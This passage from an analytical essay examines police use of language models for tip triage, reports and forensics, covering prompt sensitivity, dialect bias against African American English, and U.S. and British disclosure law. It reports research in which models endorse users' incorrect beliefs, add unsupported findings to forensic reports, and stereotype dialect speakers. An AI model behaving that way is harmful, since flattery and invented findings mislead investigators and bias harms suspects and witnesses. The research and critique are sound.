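Other police records have similar defects. Control room staff had tagged the British logs for mental ill health, among other things, and Relins and Birks at first hoped to test the model against these tags. Of 358 logs tagged for mental ill health, the model found no sign of it in 121. Many of those 121 concerned matters such as prank calls and traffic incidents. The model found strong evidence of mental ill health in another 220 logs that lacked the tag, and these often named a condition or described self-harm. Some tags may reflect information from other police systems, but the researchers decided that they could not assume the tags were correct. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* likewise found that its software looked less faithful to the crash narratives when checked against the official coded fields than when checked by human readers.

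Paying people to label the texts, the usual alternative, also has limits. The two coders in the Boston study used the same written definitions but disagreed about substance misuse in 118 of 500 narratives. When people disagree that often, an "error" by the model is partly a disagreement with whoever settled the disputes. Human labels also record only what a reader would conclude from the text, so two careful readers could agree that the tip about the boy describes a threat and both be wrong.

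### Asking the same question twice

The wording of a prompt can affect the result more than the text being classified. Relins, Birks and Lloyd ran a small Llama model on 4,000 Boston narratives with two prompts. With a prompt that quoted the definition of alcohol dependence written for human coders, the model flagged alcohol dependence in 26.5 per cent of the narratives. With a prompt the researchers had refined by trial and error, it flagged 0.5 per cent. A larger version of the model varied less, flagging 1.7 and 0.4 per cent.

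Current models' labels still depend on the wording of the prompt. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, asked three models whether news articles described terrorism, using four definitions from the scholarly literature. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, switching from one definition to another changed 39 per cent of the labels on average, mostly because the model followed the definition in the prompt. For instance, all three models labelled an attack in which gunmen killed an army general outside his home as terrorism under a definition that covers military victims, but not under one that generally excludes them.

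In the same experiments, rewording a definition without changing its meaning altered 14 per cent of Sonnet's labels on terrorism. Repeating an identical prompt altered 8 per cent of its labels in a smaller check on articles about protests and assassinations. Mamaev and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline articles, so labels on ordinary texts would probably change less, and they measured consistency, not accuracy. Still, if a minor rewording of the prompt can move a boy's tip between "urgent threat" and "possible crime", his place in the queue depends partly on luck.

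The researchers asked Sonnet to label short claims as fake news or not, sending up to 50 at a time. The claims lacked the facts that the definitions required, and Sonnet tended to give every claim in a batch the same label. When the researchers sent one batch again with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed. A police force that sends tips in batches to save money should check whether a tip's label depends on the batch.

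In tests on business texts, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that rearranging a prompt's clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while swapping in synonyms made little difference. A person's intent is a question of interpretation, and *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found answers to such questions much less stable than answers to questions that outside knowledge can settle.

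Language models can argue well for contradictory answers to the same legal question. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) took 500 American appeals on which the judges had split and asked three models, twenty times each, which side should win. Even with the settings that should make answers most repeatable, Claude 3.5 contradicted itself on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. These models date from 2024 and the questions were hard by design, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. A more lasting finding came from a legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers and found none of the analysis unsound. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. A reviewer who saw only one of those answers would have found a respectable argument and no sign that a second run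 might reverse it.

Models also tend to agree with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models endorsed a user's incorrect belief 63.7 per cent of the time on average once the user had stated it. The rate was almost the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), which tested 13 models in debates on matters of opinion, found that when a user kept openly arguing a position, agreement rose from 22 to 71 per cent over the conversation. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, describes a subtler form, in which a model accepts the client's version of events without testing it and builds a legal argument on it.

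None of these experiments involved police, but a detective who types "we think he's planning an attack, what supports that?" is giving the model a belief to agree with. The officer in *Gibson* went further and specified the result. The risk that a model will agree with the user's belief is lower when it triages tips automatically, because no detective is in the conversation and every tip gets the same prompt. The risk is greatest later, when an investigator with a theory questions a model at length about one suspect.

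### The frog and the foreign contact

Police forces and suppliers usually respond to concerns about errors by pointing out that a person checks the output. Whether that helps depends on how easy the mistake is to spot. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) describes a mistake in a Heber City police report that anyone could catch without training.

A news story in the AI Incident Database quotes someone who read a police report with a frog in it and thought, until that line, "this really looks like an officer wrote it". The film in the background was a Harry Potter film, not a Disney one, so this may have been a different report. The reader noticed the error only because it involved magic. If the television had been showing a police drama, the software might have added a threat or a second suspect, and the reader would have had no reason to question it.

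*Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a plausible mistake at a cybersecurity firm, where a model's case summary linked an employee to a foreign contact on the basis of a harmless chat log. This is an anecdote, but investigators expect to find this kind of statement in a case summary. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of American military cadets, observes that AI errors are now often plausible falsehoods instead of obvious failures.

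*Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026) tested Gemini, Llama and Qwen models on evidence from two phones. The models wrote six reports containing 612 separate claims. The evidence contradicted only four of the claims, but it did not support another 163, more than a quarter of the total. One phone contained nothing to report, and the models still produced findings for it.

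A reviewer can catch a contradicted claim fairly easily, because something in the file conflicts with it. An unsupported claim is harder to catch because the reviewer has to search the file and confirm that nothing in it supports the claim, which can take as long as writing the report.

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which of its answers a reviewer should check. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested language models on 60 problems in Indian contract law. Meta AI gave confident wrong answers to 31.7 per cent of them, often applying rules that Parliament had since amended, and rated its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave confident wrong answers to 6.7 per cent. A careful reviewer's workload may therefore depend heavily on which product the police force has bought.

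An error that the first reader misses may go unnoticed later in the case. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) points out that a police report is often the only official record of an incident, and that minor cases may get little further investigation.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

No published experiment appears to measure how often police officers catch a language model's mistakes. The nearest evidence comes from other people doing other tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

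Many older experiments probably exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who are paid by the task and had no stake in the answer. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. These studies mostly predate language models, which make their mistakes in fluent prose, but they are a good reason not to assume that a detective will behave like an online worker.

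Police reviewing tips have something in common with both groups. They know the work, and they have a strong interest in finding real threats. But officers on a night shift with a full queue also want to work quickly, and accepting a label is faster than opening the original to check it. The one-sided incentive that Citron described also applies to each officer, since a missed attack could end a career. Human review will therefore probably remove fewer false alarms than it should, even when officers don't trust the software at all.

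A police force could measure how often its officers notice the model's errors by adding old tips with deliberately wrong labels to the queue and counting how many the officers correct. The test would be cheap, and the force could report the result instead of saying only that "a human reviews every tip."

### Where people and models do better together

The largest experiment with legal professionals had encouraging results. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first got an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in its use, the second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. At the median district's level of exposure, JudgeGPT with training in its use was associated with 1,848 more resolved cases a year, an increase of 6.3 per cent. Appeals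 fell slightly, and the quality of the judges' writing did not decline.

Fewer appeals are reassuring, but an appeal rate, like an arrest rate, is an imperfect measure of error. Litigants who don't notice a mistake, or can't afford to fight it, won't appeal. Police can learn more from the training. Judges who received it used the assistant more for improving and summarising text, and less for open legal questions, where wrong answers are harder to detect. They got more out of the tool partly because they gave it work they could check.

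People and models can also help each other because they make different mistakes. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The judges were swayed by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which was legally irrelevant, while the model ignored it and followed precedent. On that task, a model's draft might have reminded a judge of the rule. On the tip about the gym, a person who knows that a dance needs lights would have to help the model.

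The most promising way to sort police text is to run the model several times and have people review the cases where its answers differ. In the Boston study, when GPT-4o gave the same negative answer ten times out of ten, the human coders agreed with it at least 98.9 per cent of the time on each of the four indicators. The model's labels matched the human ones less often when the runs disagreed. Disagreement between runs is therefore a better guide to which cases a person should check than the model's stated confidence. Repeated runs take more computing, but a force that runs its classifier only once per tip, as in the simplest set-up, does not get this information.

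This arrangement does not catch a mistake that the model makes every time. A model that classifies "light up the gym" as a shooting will probably do so on all ten runs, and unanimity would then make the label look more reliable. The best protection against such errors is for an officer to read the tip and write down her own judgement before seeing the label. This takes up much of the time the classifier was supposed to save, so a force may not want to do it for all 585 flagged tips. The force could reasonably require it for the few tips over which it is about to send officers to someone's door.

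## Are the errors worse for speakers of minority dialects?

Asking an officer to read the original tip helps only if she understands it, and officers and software often misunderstand some dialects. Most of the research concerns African American English, which more than 30 million people speak. Speech software has made more mistakes with these speakers than with white Americans, and language models tend to describe them less favourably than people who say the same thing in standard English. Nobody appears to have published a test for these errors in a real police tool.

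Software can transcribe the words incorrectly. A person or a model can also misinterpret an accurate transcript, or interpret it correctly and still judge the speaker less favorably for using the dialect. A better microphone reduces transcription errors but not prejudice, so a police force needs to know which problem it has.

### A dialect with its own rules

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) explains that African American English is a dialect, not faulty English, because it follows consistent rules of grammar and pronunciation. Several of these rules concern time. For example, "He be working" means that he usually works. The sentence can be true while he is asleep, but not if he is working today for the first time. Speakers of Standard English have to add a word such as "usually" to make this distinction.

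Suppose the woman who reported the boy upstairs had written "he be carrying a long black bag". She would mean that he regularly carries one. A reader who mistakes "be" for "is" will think he has the bag with him now, which sounds more urgent. "Finna" means "about to", so a model that treats it as filler in "I'm finna go up there" could send a real threat to the slower queue.

In African American English, a stressed "been" puts an event well in the past. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) describes an experiment in which a court reporter transcribed "That cop partner been got transferred" as "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred". The speaker meant that the transfer happened a good while ago, but the transcript loses the timing and wrongly names the partner Ben. Both mistakes would matter in a case that depended on who was on duty that night.

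### What speech software mishears

In the best-known test of speech recognition software, published in 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through products from five large companies. The average word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number spoken, was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Error rates were higher for speakers who used more features of African American English, according to *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022), a review. The interviews came from two collections, so differences in recording may explain part of the gap.

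Those figures are out of date, because speech software has changed a great deal since. Later research deals more with which sounds and words cause errors than with how large the gap is now. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) concentrates on consonants that speakers drop at the end of a word, as when "cold" sounds like "coal", which an earlier study had found to be the most frequent source of dialect-related errors. Dropping the final consonant also makes "passed" sound like "pass", so someone reading a transcript may not know whether a person passed a gun once or does so regularly. Software also makes more mistakes on the habitual "be" and on the words next to it.

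The word error rate can hide serious mistakes, because a missing "um" counts as much as a missing "not". *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) lists other failures, including attributing speech to the wrong person. In a transcript of body-worn camera footage, that error could attribute an officer's words to a suspect.

No published study appears to give speech recognition error rates by dialect for body-worn camera audio, although police already use software that drafts reports from it. The nearest work, *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024), tested software on noisy transmissions from Chicago, but the speakers were officers and dispatchers, not the people they were dealing with. Street noise and overlapping speech probably raise the error rate for everyone, but it is unknown whether they widen the gap between dialects.

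### "Give me a lawyer dog"

People also make many mistakes with African American English. American court reporters must pass a test at 95 or 98 per cent accuracy, but the test does not measure how well they transcribe nonstandard dialects (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, *Testifying While Black*, 2019). In the study, court reporters transcribed recordings of local speakers using everyday African American English. According to the lead author's account, Language Jones' *Testifying While Black*, they got 82.9 per cent of the words right and 59.5 per cent of the sentences completely right. None of them reached 95 per cent. They had enough time, since they often spent the last five seconds waiting for the next recording.

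*Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (Wisconsin State Public Defender, 2019) reports that errors changed what the speaker was saying in 31 per cent of 2,241 transcriptions. Appeals courts usually read the official transcript, so a mistake in it can remain after everyone has forgotten the testimony. The court reporters got about 17 words in 100 wrong, compared with 35 for the transcription software of 2020, but the comparison is rough because the recordings and scoring differed.

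A correct transcript can still be misread. Police in Louisiana were questioning Warren Demesme when he said that if they thought he did it, "why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". Officers must stop questioning a suspect who clearly asks for a lawyer. These officers continued, and Demesme made admissions he later tried to exclude. In *State v. Demesme* (2017), the Louisiana Supreme Court declined to hear his case. Justice Scott Crichton, writing only for himself, called the words an ambiguous reference to a "lawyer dog" and not a request for counsel.

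"Dog" was a form of address, like "mate". The result could be defended more narrowly because Demesme began with "if", but Crichton singled out "lawyer dog" as the ambiguous part. Perfect speech recognition would not have helped, although a comma before "dog" might have. A current language model would probably have interpreted the phrase correctly, and a judge who asked one what "dog" meant there might have avoided the mistake.

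### The same message in two dialects

Prejudice is harder to detect, because the reader may understand every word. Linguists have studied it since the 1960s with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers. In a later experiment, listeners judged a Black man giving an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when he used African American English than when he used standard English.

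Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the technique to language models. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a standard English version, and put every tweet into prompts such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be". They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "brilliant". For an adjective x, the score was the average over all the pairs of

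log [ P(x | dialect version) / P(x | standard version) ]

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with the dialect. The researchers repeated the test with 2,000 unpaired tweets, some in the dialect and some in standard English. They covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt mentioned Black people openly and contained no dialect, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

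The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) also describes experiments with hypothetical trials. One prompt read "He is accused of committing a crime. He says: [tweet] He should be", and the researchers recorded whether the model favoured "convicted" or "acquitted". A second set of prompts said that the person had committed first-degree murder, and the model had to choose between a life sentence and a death sentence. The preprint gives the rates for each model.

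| Model | Convicted: dialect | Convicted: standard | Death: dialect | Death: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | Not tested | Not tested | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| Overall | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

These rates do not predict what would happen in a courtroom, and only the difference between the dialects is informative. The sole evidence was a tweet on a topic such as a bad dream, and the researchers counted just two possible answers, neither of which was that the tweet proved nothing.

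The pairs also have flaws. In one, "I'm finna go to sleep" becomes "I am finally going to sleep", which mistranslates "finna". Another replaces a racial epithet, used casually, with "guy", and a model might react to the epithet alone. But the researchers also tested eight features of the dialect separately, including the habitual "be", and each produced negative stereotypes. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the result.

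Hofmann and colleagues then tested whether training on human preferences helps. In this training, people rate a model's answers and the company adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. The researchers compared GPT-3, which had not been trained this way, with GPT-3.5, which had. The openly racial stereotypes were much more favourable in GPT-3.5, but the covert ones hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03 on a scale from −2 to 2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more covert prejudice. A supplier who checks a model by asking it directly about Black people could therefore get a reassuring answer and miss the covert prejudice.

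### Newer models and other dialects

All the models in that study are now old, and companies have since changed how they train their models. Tests on newer models still find the prejudice, but its size varies a good deal.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The models rated each tweet from one to five on 12 traits, such as aggression and intelligence. When given one tweet at a time, they rated the dialect versions worse, usually by a small or moderate amount. When given both versions together, the gap generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3, although some other versions of Llama did not follow the pattern. A police force that uses a model to rank tips against one another may therefore get more biased results than one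 that submits each tip separately.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open models on judgements about tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten associated African American English with more negative adjectives when judging a roommate, and nine did for a neighbour. For a neighbour, the dialect raised the probability of "shady" by 74 per cent. But the average effects were only modestly larger than the effects of a meaningless change, such as swapping "likes red" for "likes blue". The models also sometimes raised the probability of opposite adjectives together, such as "dirty" and "clean", which suggests that some of the effect comes from confusion about unfamiliar text rather than a stereotype.

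A plausible cause is that language models are trained on little text in minority dialects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training datasets.

The problem affects more than one dialect. Abdullah and Orji found that Nigerian Pidgin more than doubled the probability of a neighbour being described as "foreign", while formal Nigerian English attracted fewer negative adjectives than standard American English. A model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) compared 350 Wikipedia passages in seven regional dialects with standard German versions. All ten models tested, including GPT-5 Mini, showed bias. Llama 3.1, for example, consistently steered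 the dialect writer towards jobs that need less education. None of these studies covers a British dialect such as Multicultural London English, so British police have even less evidence to rely on.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025), the most relevant study for threat assessment, collected emotion labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles. Only Black annotators fluent in African American Vernacular English labelled the tweets with many features of that dialect. Among tweets labelled as containing no anger, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier of the older, trained kind, wrongly found anger in 60 per cent of the dialect-heavy ones and 25 per cent of the others. GPT-4o mini made far fewer such errors overall, but its error rate was still 2.8 times as high on dialect-heavy tweets as on the others.

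Some of this may come from misunderstanding and some from prejudice. Dorn and colleagues note that a white reader can take "You're a fool" as an insult when it is a joke between Black friends. The sample is small, and one or two people labelled each dialect-heavy tweet, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014.

Models can also label the same message differently depending on whether it is written in dialect or standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the label differed between the dialect and standard versions in 15 to 53 per cent of pairs. Some of those differences may come from imperfect translation, since another model wrote the standard versions. The same models were more likely to continue dialect text in standard English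 than in dialect. A model that drafts a witness statement might likewise replace a dialect speaker's exact words with its own interpretation of them.

### Whose words does the model judge?

These experiments are good evidence that models react to dialect, but much weaker evidence about how that would affect a police tool. Most of the texts were tweets, and most of the prompts were about the writer's character. A triage prompt is about whether an incident is urgent, and a description of a man with a gun in a corridor should outweigh any effect of grammar. In Guey and colleagues' study of emergency calls, irrelevant details mattered mainly when the seriousness of the call was unclear, and dialect may well work the same way. The newest commercial model in the dialect tests, GPT-5 Mini, is also well behind the models a police force could buy in late 2026.

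The effect of an error also depends on who wrote the text. On a tip line, the model classifies the words of the person reporting. If it wrongly labels them as angry, it may exaggerate the danger from whoever she names. If it rates her as less trustworthy or less articulate, it may put a genuine warning at the back of the queue, so that the police fail to protect her. When police search a suspect's phone or assess a threat he posted, the model classifies his own words, and a false finding of aggression counts directly against him. A test that shows only that a model is biased against a dialect does not establish which of these errors a particular tool will make.

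### Doubling the false positive rate

In the earlier example, a classifier caught 90 per cent of genuine tips and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless ones, and about 15 per cent of its flags were correct. Suppose the false positive rate is 10 per cent for tips in a minority dialect, roughly the doubling that Dorn and colleagues found for anger. Out of 10,000 such tips, 100 of them genuine, the classifier now flags 90 genuine tips and 990 harmless ones:

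precision = 90 / (90 + 990) ≈ 8.3 per cent

An officer would visit 11 harmless people for every genuine case among speakers of minority dialects, compared with five or six among other speakers. The label "urgent threat" looks the same on her screen for both groups, so it gives her no reason to trust it less for one of them.

A police force that checks only its overall results could easily miss a higher error rate for speakers of a minority dialect. Suppose a fifth of its 10,000 tips are in the dialect and the base rate is the same in both groups.

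| | Dialect tips | Other tips | All tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Genuine and flagged | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Harmless but flagged | 198 | 396 | 594 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 15.4% | 13.2% |

Overall precision falls only from 15.4 to 13.2 per cent, which could pass for a bad month. But a third of the false alarms now come from a fifth of the tips. (Equal false positive rates are only one of several competing definitions of fairness.)

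Averaging across labels can also hide this disparity. Across all the emotions that Dorn and colleagues studied, GPT-4o mini was slightly more precise on dialect-heavy tweets than on the full sample, but in the dialect-heavy tweets it falsely detected anger far more often and missed joy four times as often.

### Testing, translation and expert transcription

The most useful remedy is to test the tool separately on each dialect that a police force often encounters. A force would need about 435 harmless tips in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 5 to 10 per cent, and most forces could collect that many. Measuring how often the tool misses threats is much harder, because only 20 of the 2,000 dialect tips in the example report genuine threats.

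People who know the dialect should supply the labels, because otherwise the test will count labelers' misunderstandings as right answers. A force could also use the matched-guise design, asking fluent speakers to write the same tip in both dialects and running both versions through its real prompt. A change of label would point to the dialect, as long as the force first checks how often the label changes when it repeats an identical tip. This doesn't require a record of anyone's race. But *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites evidence that artificial dialect text understates the effect of real dialect, so a force should test real messages too.

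Telling the model which dialect it is reading could increase its bias. Bui and colleagues found more bias when the prompt named the dialect than when the model was only given text written in it. Kondapally and colleagues found the same for two of their three models when the tweets were presented side by side.

Translating each message into standard English first might keep a biased model from detecting the dialect. But the classification would then depend on the translation, which can lose the detail that matters, as the mistake over "finna" shows. If police translate messages, the officer should see the original as well.

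Retraining has had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained a Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. When it rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for about half the traits but widened for others, including aggression. Instructions to be fair sometimes worked better, but less reliably. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* instead adjusted the model's internal calculations as it ran, which shifted its preference towards the dialect more than retraining did. A police force that rents a commercial model can't do this because it has no access to the model's internals, and a greater preference for the dialect doesn't mean the model will judge a threat correctly. In 2024 Sharese King, who worked on the Hofmann study, said "we don't have a solution yet", according to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*,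 and later work offers partial fixes at best.

For recorded speech, the best protection is an expert transcriber who knows the dialect and can listen to the original audio. Hiring by race would not achieve this, because the Black court reporters in the experiment by Jones and colleagues did not do significantly better than the others. Police would not need an expert for every jail call, since they could use software to find the relevant minutes and ask the expert to transcribe only the passages they mean to rely on. But software that mistranscribes a call may never select it, so the defence should be able to choose passages as well.

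### Why equal protection claims are hard to win

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids American states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws", and courts hold the federal government to the same standard. But in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a policy is not unconstitutional merely because it harms one race more than another. So someone challenging a tool that wrongly flags twice as many messages from Black suspects would also have to prove a discriminatory purpose. In *Davis*, Black applicants to the police force in Washington, DC, failed a written test of verbal skill about four times as often as white applicants. They lost because the unequal results did not prove that the police had meant to discriminate.

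Knowing about the harm isn't enough either. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), officials must have chosen a policy at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A police force that learns of the higher error rate and keeps the tool because it saves time would probably be acting in spite of the effect.

Statistics from other cases rarely prove discriminatory purpose in a defendant's own case. Warren McCleskey, a Black man whom Georgia had sentenced to death for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After adjusting for other factors, it found that defendants whose victims were white were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those whose victims were Black. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court assumed the study was valid but ruled against him 5–4, because the study did not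 prove that anyone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

A defendant flagged by a language model could have evidence that McCleskey could not get, since nobody could rerun his trial with a victim of another race. An expert with access to the model can rewrite the defendant's message in standard English, keep everything else the same, and count how often the label changes. That could show that the dialect caused the flag in this case. It still would not show that any official intended this result. The supplier may not have known about the effect, the officer saw only a label, and a model has no purpose of the kind the Court requires.

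The government could also argue that the tool responds to language, not race. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), a prosecutor had removed Spanish-speaking jurors because he doubted that they would accept the official interpreter's version of the testimony. The Court upheld the conviction, and the lead opinion treated his reason as race-neutral. African American English is closely connected with race, but not all Black Americans speak it and some people of other races do.

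Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a practice that puts a racial group at a particular disadvantage can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate, unless the police can justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A claimant would still need evidence of the disadvantage, and no published figures on police language models provide it.

In the United States, the best evidence of purpose would probably be in the prompt. An instruction to treat "street slang" as a sign of gang membership would not prove racial intent by itself, but it might if combined with emails about whom the police expected it to catch. A defendant may struggle to get the prompt or the emails. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that defendants who allege racially selective prosecution can get discovery on that claim only if they first produce some evidence that the government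 could have prosecuted similar people of other races but did not. If courts applied that rule to classifiers, a defendant would need evidence about how the tool treated other people before he could see the records most likely to contain it.

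## What must the defence be told?

A defendant can see police records without alleging discrimination, because prosecutors must disclose certain evidence in every criminal trial. But courts and legislatures wrote most of the disclosure rules with witness statements, laboratory reports and deals with informants in mind.

Suppose police visit the boy with the tripod, see a hunting rifle, search his phone and arrest him, and prosecutors charge him with planning an attack. His lawyer would want six records: the prompt, the model's output, the model's version, its error rate, a log of any edits officers made to the output, and the list of messages the model rejected as irrelevant. The general disclosure rules don't name any of these records.

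### Evidence that helps the accused

John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery but said his companion had killed the victim. Prosecutors withheld a statement in which the companion confessed to the killing. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that due process requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment, whether or not they acted in good faith. Under later cases, evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result.

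*Giglio v. United States* (1972) applied this duty to evidence that undermines a witness. One prosecutor had promised the main witness that he would not be charged, and the witness then told the jury that nobody had promised him anything. The Court ordered a new trial, even though the trial prosecutor had not known of the promise. The duty also covers what the police know, so it can apply to a detective's slanted prompt that the prosecutor has never heard of.

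These duties are weaker in practice. Prosecutors decide before trial whether a record might change the result, usually without knowing what the defence will argue. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose evidence that would discredit a witness before a guilty plea. Since most convictions come from pleas, a defendant convicted partly because of a generated report may never see the officer's edits to it.

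Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure covers some evidence that *Brady* does not. On request, federal prosecutors must let the defence inspect documents and data in the government's possession that are material to preparing the defence, that the government plans to use in its main case at trial, or that came from the defendant. Similar terms apply to the results of scientific tests. But the rule exempts internal documents that government agents make while investigating the case. That exemption could cover a detective's question to a chatbot about a defendant, but it should not cover a standing triage prompt, because nobody wrote the prompt for that defendant's case.

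England and Wales have a lower threshold. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, prosecutors must disclose any unused material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or helping the accused, and nobody has to show that it would change the result. In the Crown Court, once the defence has set out its case in a written statement, it can ask a judge to order disclosure of particular items. The weak point is the police schedule of unused material, because an officer who thinks of a classifier as office software may not list its records.

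Courts have ruled on few of these records, so the table gives likely answers, not settled law.

| Record | *Brady* and *Giglio* | Rule 16 | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes, if it shows a slanted request and could change the result | Perhaps, unless it is an internal document | Yes, if slanted or one-sided |
| Output | Yes, if it favours the accused and could change the result | Yes, if material to the defence | Yes, if it could help the accused |
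| Model version | Rarely | Perhaps, if an expert needs it | Perhaps, if the defence disputes the output |
| Error rate | Yes, if high and the prosecution relies on the output | Probably, if the prosecution relies on the output | Yes, if it casts doubt on the case |
| Edit log | Yes, if it undermines an important witness | Perhaps, unless it is an internal document | Yes, if it undermines the officer's account |
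| Rejected messages | Yes, if favourable and material | Yes, if they came from the defendant's phone | Yes, if they could help the accused |

The rejected messages about the tripod and the lights give the boy his strongest claim. But prosecutors can often satisfy *Brady* by handing over everything. In *United States v. Skilling* (2009), which arose from the collapse of the energy company Enron, prosecutors disclosed several hundred million pages. The appeals court found no violation, partly because the defence could search the files electronically.

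The model version and an ordinary prompt are harder to get under *Brady*, which covers only favourable evidence, because neither helps the defence by itself. Yet an expert needs both to rerun the classification, and often nobody can know whether the evidence is favourable until the expert has done so. The force may also have no error rate to disclose because it never measured one.

### How a lead disappears

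The boy's lawyer may never learn that there is anything to request. The model labels the tip "urgent threat", an officer visits that evening, and the boy's father opens the door with the rifle visible behind him. The officer's application for a warrant accurately states that police received a tip from a neighbour and then saw a rifle. The prosecutor has no reason to ask why the officer went that evening rather than the following week, and the officer may not know that a model had ranked the tip.

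In *Digital Parallel Construction*, a column for defence lawyers, Resch compares such omissions to an older practice in which agents identified a suspect from classified intelligence, arranged an apparently routine traffic stop, and began the official account with the stop. An officer who leaves out a step that seemed unimportant can produce the same result without being dishonest.

Resch advises lawyers to look for the moment when police suddenly knew something that the disclosed material cannot explain. For example, police might have visited within an hour of receiving a tip when the backlog was three days. He also advises lawyers to ask which software processed the material, in what order, with what settings, and what records it keeps by default, rather than "Did you use AI?" An officer who does not think of the tip system as AI can honestly answer "no" to that question.

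Learning about the classifier may still not help the defendant. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can attack a warrant if the officer's sworn statement contained a deliberate or reckless falsehood, and many courts treat omissions the same way. The judge then corrects the statement and asks whether probable cause remains. The missing label may make no difference when the statement also includes a rifle and a neighbour's tip. Some courts also treat *Brady* mainly as a right to a fair trial, as Resch acknowledges, and are less willing to apply it to the basis for a search. Rule 16 may be more useful, because the Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Soto-Zuniga* (2016) that it covers documents relevant to whether a search was constitutional.

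Prosecutors can reasonably reply that the rifle is real however the police found it. That reply is weaker when the lead affects how people interpret later evidence. An officer who has read "urgent threat" may see a hunting rifle as part of a plan, and a witness shown a photograph chosen by software may become sure they recognise the face. These disclosure duties also don't help a boy whom police visit and question but never charge, because nobody has to disclose anything without a prosecution.

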